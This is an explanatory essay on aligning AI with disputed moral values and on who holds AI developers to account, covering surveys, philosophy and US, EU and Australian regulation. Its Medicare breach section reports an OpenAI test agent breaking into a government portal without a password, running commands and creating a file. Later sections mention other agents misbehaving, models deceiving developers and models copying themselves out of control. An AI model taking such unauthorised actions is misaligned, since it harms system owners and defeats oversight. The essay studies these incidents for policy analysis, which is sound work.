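The best-known study of moral disagreement about machines is the Moral Machine, an online game in which visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied, and the researchers sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, while the largely Latin American Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

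Anyone could play the Moral Machine game, and many players were young men, so the clusters reflect the website's visitors more than national populations. The game also made players choose a victim. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option in 2020 of having a car treat human lives equally, most chose it. The preference for sparing younger people appeared in all three clusters, but a German ethics commission had already decided in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age.

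In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied people in a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who completed a survey and then talked to 21 language models. Each person was asked to hold two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

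In the survey, people rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They varied widely in how much they cared about a model being aligned with their values. The average score for this was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and the answers nearly followed a bell curve, so about a third of them would have been below 28 or above 80.

What people called important in the survey was also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing one answer over another, though Kirk and colleagues think the subject, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Background influenced what people talked about, but participants of varied backgrounds raised every topic, which is a reason not to treat a country as having a single view. The sample probably understates disagreement, since everyone spoke English and the group was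 disproportionately white, Western and educated. Like the Moral Machine, PRISM is now partly out of date, because people were judging the chatbots of 2023.

The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 experiment, has tried to keep such evidence up to date. In its Global Dialogues, which began in 2024, about a thousand people at a time from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's written answers. Repeated rounds can show whether an agreement lasts as AI changes, but are less able to show whether people would keep their views after a long argument with someone who disagrees.

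Surveys that do not mention AI show much wider moral differences. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites estimates that roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Such punishment remains lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, and consensual sex between people of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries.

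People's behavior can also differ from what they think is right. About 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, but a far smaller share of adults think physical punishment is necessary. Violent discipline includes shouting and insults, which explains part of the gap. Even so, a chatbot trained on what parents do would learn something different from one trained on what they believe.

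Neither this research nor the New Zealand referendum measured considered judgements, which are the views people keep after learning the relevant facts, hearing objections and thinking about similar cases. The referendum question described the smack as part of "good" correction, so a voter who thought most smacking harmful could still have voted against making it a crime.

### The same principle for different reasons

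The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that a free society will always contain reasonable people whose moral and religious beliefs conflict. He thought they could still reach an overlapping consensus, supporting the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because every person is sacred, and a utilitarian because it causes more suffering than it prevents. They can support the same ban without settling whose moral view is right.

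Gabriel applies this idea to AI because building in a single moral theory, even a true one, would impose it on people who had not been persuaded by evidence and reason. He thinks agreement within each country is not enough, because some popular practices are oppressive, national moralities conflict, and AI may be hard to separate by country. His main candidate for a global consensus is human rights, which people have defended from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. He notes that rights against violence have wide support but give a system little guidance about what to do, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

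The father's request shows that two countries can accept the same human right and still disagree widely about what it requires. Australia and New Zealand have both ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires governments to protect children from "all forms of physical or mental violence". The committee that monitors the treaty says this includes smacking. New Zealand's law follows that reading, but New South Wales's does not. A company that trained its chatbot to respect the convention would still have to choose a reading, and the ratifications would not show which one people accept.

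Ethical codes for AI have the same weakness. Gabriel discusses a 2019 study by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who examined 84 documents and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But they differed substantially on what these principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. "Fairness", for example, may require only that a system treat people without bias, or also that its benefits reach the poor. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

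Gabriel thought in 2020 that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature. He wanted principles that came from many cultures, gave concrete guidance and kept people's support after they saw the results. Gabriel and Ghazavi add that a consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion, partly because its legitimacy depends on first recognising people's right to speak and have influence.

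About eight in ten Americans want their government to ensure human control of AI, so it seems a promising principle. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people choosing under fair conditions would want opportunities for human control, both for safety and because they value their own freedom. But these two reasons can require opposite rules. Suppose an AI agent runs a diabetic man's insulin pump, and he orders a dose that it calculates to be dangerous. People who want human control for safety may prefer the agent to hold back the dose until a doctor approves, while those who want it for freedom may prefer the agent to warn him and then obey.

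The pump's designers also have to decide how much control to give the man. They could make him approve every dose, which would wake him at night, or only let him switch the pump off. If his wife also has access, they have to decide whose order the pump follows when the two conflict.

An overlapping consensus is useful when people's different reasons lead to the same rule in nearly every case, as they do with torture. People's reasons for wanting human control of AI, however, affect which rule they would accept as soon as somebody has to write one. A better way to test agreement would therefore be to describe several difficult cases and ask people to choose between specific responses.

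### Choosing without knowing your own position

In his earlier book *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed a thought experiment that does not depend on existing agreement. People choose principles for society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, talents or moral beliefs, so nobody can design a rule to suit themselves. Rawls expected people to protect the worst-off, whereas John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up everyone's welfare, expected them to maximise the total.

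Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea on 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant played in a group of four, harvesting trees in fields of differing quality with help from an AI assistant. The other players were computer programs, though in most of the studies the researchers presented them as people. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

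In four of the five studies, people who did not know their field were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 times those of people who knew their field. If half of the people who knew their field had chosen it, 72 percent of those who did not know would have done so. The fifth study showed the principles only as charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and it found no significant effect. People may need to read a principle in words before they think about whether it is fair, although the fifth study was also much smaller than the second.

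The researchers then assigned everyone a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, this put some people who had chosen to help the worst-off at a disadvantage under that principle. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Asking people to reconsider in this way comes closer to capturing a considered judgement than a single survey question does. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants didn't actually lose anything by keeping the principle.

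Fairness seems to have mattered more than attitudes to risk or politics. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent and political orientation for less. Fairness is an incomplete explanation, though, because the veil also had an effect in the fourth study, where participants knew that the other players were programs.

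The veil is attractive for the father's request because anyone choosing a rule might turn out to be the boy. But people who believe that an occasional smack makes a child safer or kinder could still choose to allow it. The experiments hid people's fields but not their moral beliefs, which no experimenter can hide. Everyone also agreed on what it meant to be worse off, because success in the game was measured in trees, whereas people who argue about smacking disagree about what is good for the child. The studies therefore show that the veil can reduce self-interest, which is a different obstacle from moral disagreement. At least the larger studies recruited only UK residents, and Weidinger and colleagues call for tests across cultures and with more than two principles.

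It is also unclear whether Rawls's theory covers a company's chatbot. He meant his principles for society's main institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether these include private companies or only institutions that can coerce people by law. On the narrower reading, his principles would guide AI legislation but not a company's model specification.

### A floor that majorities may not remove

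Kazeev and Phan oppose training AI to match what most people want, because some widely held values do great harm. They would instead train models to be competent while meeting fixed requirements for factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those requirements, a model would adapt to local language, customs and assumptions, such as which country's contract law a question is about. It would also respect real differences of value, such as whether to put personal ambition or family first. A majority could not vote to remove the requirements, but developers would publish each version with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

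Kazeev and Phan argue for these particular requirements because each can be tested by something other than popularity. People can check a factual claim against the world, advice against its results, and a model's stated confidence against its own estimates. They can check the rule of law by looking at whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone. Kazeev and Phan see no comparable test for views about the proper role of women. They accept that the choice to rely on outside tests is itself part of a tradition, but reply that developers already train models to be accurate and honest even where users reward flattery.

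The floor settles some hard cases. If a government required chatbots to call homosexuality a disease, a model that met the accuracy requirement could not comply. Kazeev and Phan distinguish compelled falsehoods like this from laws that make a company leave something out, such as the European right to have some personal information removed from search results. They argue that a model may obey the second kind if it interprets the law narrowly and the company discloses what it has done as far as the law permits.

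The four requirements are less helpful in the case of the father in Sydney. To be accurate, the chatbot would have to tell him that the World Health Organization associates physical punishment with harm to children's development and mental health. But because smacking is lawful in Sydney, the chatbot could also answer his question without breaking any of the requirements. Even the competence requirement doesn't rule this out, because Kazeev and Phan judge advice by the user's own goal, which may be obedience at bedtime. They plainly do not want chatbots to endorse hitting children, but to rule it out they would need a further principle about protecting people other than the user, which would be harder to defend as neutral.

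Some of Kazeev and Phan's evidence that majorities hold harmful values is also weaker than it looks. They cite a survey in which 68 percent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. People who hate corruption can still agree with that statement. Attitudes to same-sex relationships are a better example, because surveys in many countries have found that majorities reject such relationships. A minimum standard that protects gay users would deliberately overrule those majorities, and Kazeev and Phan think developers should say so openly.

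### Obeying the law

A chatbot that followed the law would refuse to answer the father in Auckland. In Sydney it could answer him but would not have to, because Kolt and colleagues treat the law only as a minimum. The main attraction of this approach is that people who lost the argument about smacking have often already accepted parliament's right to decide it.

The approach requires somebody to decide whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, or where the developer, the user or the people affected are. Suppose the Sydney family is on holiday in Auckland and the father asks what he should do once they are home. New Zealand's law would apply if the rule were based on his location, and that of New South Wales if it were based on where he would smack the boy. If it were based on the developer's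 location, the law might be California's. Courts have rules for such conflicts, but it is not yet settled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose the rule for an AI system.

Strict obedience can also go further than lawmakers intended. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators write many laws expecting officials to enforce them only partly. New Zealand's police, for example, can overlook a trivial smack. An AI agent that reported every parent who asked about smacking would remove that discretion, even though no parliament had voted to remove it.

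Unjust laws are a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would clearly not follow laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but they find other cases less clear. They also warn that a system free to choose which laws to obey could weaken the rule of law. Human rights might serve as a fallback when national law violates them. In one of the 67 countries that criminalise gay sex, this could allow a chatbot to help a man meet his partner safely, against local law and probably local opinion. But relying on human rights brings back the problem with the convention on children's rights, which two democracies with similar legal traditions interpret differently.

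### Leaving the disagreement in place

Other researchers doubt that people need to reach agreement, and want AI systems to represent their lasting differences. Freedman describes three ways to do this, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024.

- *Overton pluralism*: the answer covers the range of reasonable views. The chatbot tells the father why some parents defend mild smacking and why others oppose it.
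- *Steerable pluralism*: the user or the company running the service chooses a perspective. The father could select a traditional adviser or a progressive one.
- *Distributional pluralism*: answers vary in proportion to opinion. If 30 percent of people approved of smacking, about three in ten fathers would get instructions.

The last of these could be useful for simulating a survey but would be absurd as a way to treat individual fathers. Letting the user choose is more sensible, though the boy still gets no choice. Presenting several views works well when someone wants to understand a controversy, but less well when he wants help to act, because the chatbot still has to decide whether to give the instructions.

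*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) gives some evidence on whether discussion removes such differences. In two Montréal studies, with 12 and 28 participants, people judged pictures of streets. They agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion in small groups brought them closer together on some criteria, but disagreement remained. The studies were very small, and opinions about streets may be easier to change than beliefs about raising children.

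Mushkani also worked with 30 community organisations to collect 37,710 comparisons of images, and used them to retrain a model that generates pictures of public spaces. Residents then compared the new model with the original 2,100 times. They favoured the new one 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. A developer who ignored the neutral judgements could report a 70 percent success rate, but residents preferred the new model in only a third of cases. Mushkani proposes that cities log such disagreements and negotiate over them, instead of treating them as errors in the data.

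Freedman adds that disagreement should stay visible because values change. If researchers had built AI in 1956 and trained it on their own values, she argues, people today would find it repressive, and its wide use would have held back moral change. This is a reason to avoid a long list of permanent limits, but it counts less against a short one, because later generations are unlikely to see a ban on helping to injure children as a prejudice of the 2020s.

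When people continue to disagree, they need a procedure for deciding what an AI system does in the meantime, and they can disagree about that procedure too. New Zealand's parliament banned smacking, but voters opposed the ban in a referendum, so each side has a reason to prefer the procedure it won. People would therefore have to decide which procedure prevails before they know the result. This is a modest version of the veil of ignorance that people could use in practice. They can choose how to settle disputes before they know which disputes will come up and whether they will be in the majority, even though they still know what they believe about children.

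## Who is responsible for these decisions, and who holds them to account?

Companies make most of the decisions about how AI systems should behave, while people still argue about what those decisions should be and who should make them. At the end of 2026, developers write the rules for their own models and can rewrite them. Laws in the European Union and a few American states make developers explain how they manage serious risks, but seldom give anyone outside the company a say in its decisions. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, the company apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and faced no penalty.

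### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who ask who is responsible for an AI system may mean any of four things.

- *Authority to decide*: the right to choose what happens, such as whether to release a model.
- *Duty to prevent harm*: the obligation to take reasonable care beforehand.
- *Duty to explain*: the obligation to tell others what happened and to answer their questions.
- *Liability*: the obligation to pay compensation or accept punishment afterwards.

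Being responsible for a decision can mean making it, having a duty to guard against harm, having to explain what went wrong, or paying for the damage. A landlord who installs a cheap boiler is usually responsible in all four ways, because she chose it, must have it serviced, has to answer an inspector's questions after a leak, and pays for the damage. With AI, these responsibilities often fall to different people. An outside tester may have a duty to look for dangers but no authority to stop a release, and a company may fully explain a failure without paying for the damage.

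Suppose a customer tells her bank's AI agent to "close my old accounts", and it closes one that she shares with her brother, whose rent payment then fails. The developer had trained the model to finish tasks without asking many questions. An outside tester had checked whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but not how it handled joint accounts. The bank let the agent close accounts without asking for confirmation, and the customer gave a vague instruction. Any of the four might have prevented the loss by choosing differently, so each can truthfully say that someone else might have prevented it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same difficulty among government officials in 1980 and called it the problem of many hands.

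Courts can divide the cost among several parties at fault, but they need evidence of what each one did. Much of it is in the developer's training records, which the brother has never seen and the bank may have no right to inspect, so liability is hard to enforce without a duty to explain.

Criminal law is also hard to apply to AI systems. Kolt and colleagues point out that these systems are not currently legal persons, and that concepts such as intent may not suit them. If an AI agent rather than a clerk empties an account, a prosecutor may find that nobody meant it to happen.

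### What companies decide for themselves

OpenAI can change its Model Spec without outside approval, and Anthropic can do the same with its constitution. Companies also control their safety policies, which describe the tests and safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But it also frees Anthropic from having to pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

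The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on promises. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. If a company dismissed its auditor, the government could not penalize it under the accord. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might face a claim for deceiving customers, but that would punish only the advertising.

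The US government's checks on new models are also voluntary. In June, Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies review frontier models if the developer agrees, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York legally require some of these practices. The table lists the main duties for developers of the most capable models, with the accord for comparison.

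| Rule | Main duties | Who checks | Highest fine | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation | Anyone can report a critical incident |
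| New York, RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the financial regulator, attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Read what developers publish |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | The auditor | None | Nothing formal |

The EU's law is the strongest of these. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, though only on the European market. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the highest EU fine would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing past incidents in which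 its agents may have misbehaved. California's maximum fine for one violation would therefore equal about two days of that spending.

SB 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, and it must not make false statements about following the framework. The attorney general can therefore hold a company to its current framework but cannot stop it from adopting a weaker one. Anthropic could lawfully drop its pledge to pause as long as it published a reason.

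The usefulness of a duty to report depends on how the law defines an incident. California's SB 53 covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and signs that a model is deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Kolt and colleagues note that the California and New York laws both refer to models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. If an agent broke into a website and hurt nobody, the incident would probably not meet California's definition. Even if it did, the developer would have to report it to a Californian agency, not to the website's owner.

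Illinois has its own frontier AI safety law, SB 315. Representative Lori Trahan's office has proposed turning the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. According to Roll Call, the office said this would create national standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, and state attorneys general would still enforce them.

Two more California measures deal with the people who do the checking. The version of AB 1405 that legislators debated in 2025 required AI auditors to register with a state agency and let anybody report an auditor's misconduct to it. SB 813 concerns state-approved private organisations that check developers' safety measures. An early draft gave developers certified by such an organisation a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also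 have reduced injured people's chances of compensation.

California and New York do not let ordinary people sue a developer for breaking the safety duties in the table. An injured person can still sue under older laws on negligence or defective products, but would have to prove that the model caused the injury. The attorney general, by contrast, only has to show that the developer broke a rule.

### The Medicare breach

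Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct the best-documented test of these arrangements. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password.

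OpenAI later said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past tests | OpenAI |
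| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail in a daily check | Services Australia's security team |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | Services Australia |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | Central government |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | The public |
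| 6 October | OpenAI apologises to a parliamentary inquiry | The public |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach because it failed to monitor its own test, and then chose to wait at least 29 more days before telling anyone. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports a second explanation from Kwon, that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts instead of ministers.

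Both explanations are believable, but neither justifies a month's silence. OpenAI could have reported the weakness in the portal, which other attackers might have found, while it investigated the rest. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, even met Altman in September, about a week before the government formally learned of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That account does not say whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

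The Australian government also made mistakes. Its portal had a weakness that an agent could exploit without a password, and the e-mail took nine days to get from Services Australia's inbox to the prime minister's office. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's message.

In this case, the four kinds of responsibility did not all fall on the same party. OpenAI alone had the authority to run the test, and no Australian had agreed to take part. The duty to prevent harm fell on both OpenAI, which let a model without the usual safeguards reach the internet, and Services Australia, which had to secure its portal. OpenAI did explain itself in public, though Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, and nobody has been held liable.

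HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecution would have been difficult anyway. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and OpenAI says the breach was accidental.

### What Australia did next

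On 24 September the government commissioned a review of whether existing offences, penalties and reporting duties were adequate, as set out in the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department carried out the review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, so the agency that had overlooked the e-mail helped to judge the government's response to it.

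In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested national security as the reason. Marles said the unpublished report showed that Australia's cybersecurity agencies were among the best in the world. He may be right, but the public cannot check, and a government that criticises a company for poor disclosure should be able to release at least a shortened version.

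The Australian government plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the review only asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, and that ministers do not expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

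The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The proposed offence would avoid the problem of intent, because a court would examine the company's precautions instead of what anybody meant the agent to do. The dispute would then be about what counts as reasonable for a new kind of system, on which the developer is often the leading expert.

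Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. But Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI itself, and severe penalties could make the next company keep quiet. A company that cares only about money will report a breach if

F_r < p × F_h

where F_r is the fine for a breach it reports, F_h is the fine for one it hides, and p is the chance that somebody discovers a hidden breach. If that chance is 10 percent and both fines are $10 million, hiding the breach costs $1 million on average and reporting it costs $10 million. To make honesty cheaper, the government would have to raise the fine for hiding a breach above $100 million or cut the fine for a reported one below $1 million.

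The review recommended exploring protections for developers and others who disclose incidents promptly. OpenAI says it would welcome mandatory reporting. Its support is useful, but OpenAI has already told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, so it also has an interest in rivals having to do the same.

### State or national rules?

In the United States, the argument over who should make the rules is mostly about whether Congress should preempt state laws. A national law can set either a floor or a ceiling for state rules. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and one state gave them three, a floor would keep the three-day limit in that state, while a ceiling would make the limit 15 days everywhere.

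Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, rather than the states, must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Their argument is strong when applied to frontier models. States cannot negotiate with China, and developers, who release the same model in every state, cannot easily train separate versions for Illinois and Texas.

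Industry groups also object to the cost of conflicting state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, the head of a trade association, that such conflicts could drive smaller businesses out of some states. His example was laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so. That problem is real, but it comes from rules on how people use online services, whereas the frontier AI laws of California and New York apply only to a few of the largest developers.

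Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel that states can test different rules and give Congress examples to build on. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

A draft federal bill in June 2026 would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads an AI safety group, objected that it would turn the current minimum standards into a maximum. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the same time limit in a later bill.

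In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agent was an unreleased model in a test, so a state law about customers' use of AI would not have applied. During those three years, only Congress could have made new rules aimed at such tests. States would still have had their general fraud and consumer protection laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the Texas attorney general has sued OpenAI under laws of this kind, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe.

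Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed court challenges to state AI laws and told agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from states with "onerous" ones. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from both parties to the order's legal basis. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said that an executive order "can't block states".

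Minimum national rules that states could exceed would keep the benefits of both systems, at some cost to companies that operate nationwide. The case for preventing states from setting stricter rules is much weaker while the national rules are voluntary, because doing so would replace enforceable state duties with promises.

### Auditors or a licensing agency?

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that developers should not be the only ones checking their own work. They disagree about whether to rely on private auditors, who report on a company's safety measures, or on a government agency that can refuse permission.

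Audits require less government and can begin sooner, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. An AI auditor who wants next year's contract would have the same reason to be lenient. Legislators in Utah are considering how to prevent this, according to Keith. The state could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund that developers pay into.

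Schruers raises the more basic problem that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. Accountants can compare a company's books with agreed standards, but AI auditors have no agreed standard for which test results make a model safe enough. Until one exists, they can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but not whether what it promised was adequate.

Representative Greg Casar, who wants to pause frontier development, rejects relying only on auditors funded by AI companies. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that he argues that if the heads of these companies compare the danger to nuclear weapons, the country needs a federal agency like the one it created for nuclear technology. The comparison supports licensing AI but offers less guidance on how to do it, because nuclear regulators understand the physics of the reactors they inspect, while nobody can yet reliably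 predict what a model will do by inspecting it.

A Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before releasing them. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the department could nationalise a model if it judged certain dangers likely enough. The article objects that few people will want to advance a technology that the government can take from them. This is a reasonable objection to nationalisation, but a much weaker one to a power to delay a release, because the company would still own the model.

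Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not released the agent. An auditor who examined OpenAI's test environment beforehand might have asked why a model without the usual safeguards could reach the open internet. Rules that apply only at release therefore miss a growing part of the risk, whoever enforces them.

Both approaches also need people who can do the work. Australia intends to have its AI Safety Institute test models while the new regulator imposes penalties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would carry out the plan and the penalties, with its chief executive saying, "Where are those people in the plan?"

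### Emergency powers

Some proposals would let officials stop a dangerous model immediately. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Two of the bills before Congress would give a cabinet secretary similar powers.

The main reason for such powers is speed, because a government that had to win a full court case first would be too late. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that AI had cut the time attackers take to exploit a newly detected software weakness from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics.

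Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fear that officials would abuse the power. Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that concern about catastrophic AI risk could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened. Londono wants a clear threshold for shutting down a model and a role for a judge. Their fear has some basis in American history. The national emergency over Iran that President Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. A president with the power to switch off models could also use it against a company that criticised him, or shortly before an election.

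A simple calculation shows why the threshold matters. Suppose that shutting down a model for three days would cost its users $300 million, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and that the shutdown would be certain to prevent it. The shutdown would be worthwhile on average whenever the chance of catastrophe was above 0.3 percent. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 0.3 percent from 0.1 percent, so an official could use this reasoning to justify almost any order.

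A better threshold would be something a judge can check, such as evidence that a model is attacking other computers or has copied itself outside its developer's control. Officials could act at once, but the order would lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. Britain already puts time limits on other emergency powers. Under a 2004 law, emergency regulations expire after at most 30 days, and much sooner if parliament does not approve them. Such limits would make abuses shorter and more public, though they would not prevent all of them.

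A government also cannot use an emergency power if it does not know about the emergency. No Australian official could have ordered a halt in June, because even OpenAI had not noticed what its agent was doing. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time, and that this had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That is far less than 83 days, but much longer than the ten hours in Burke's warning.
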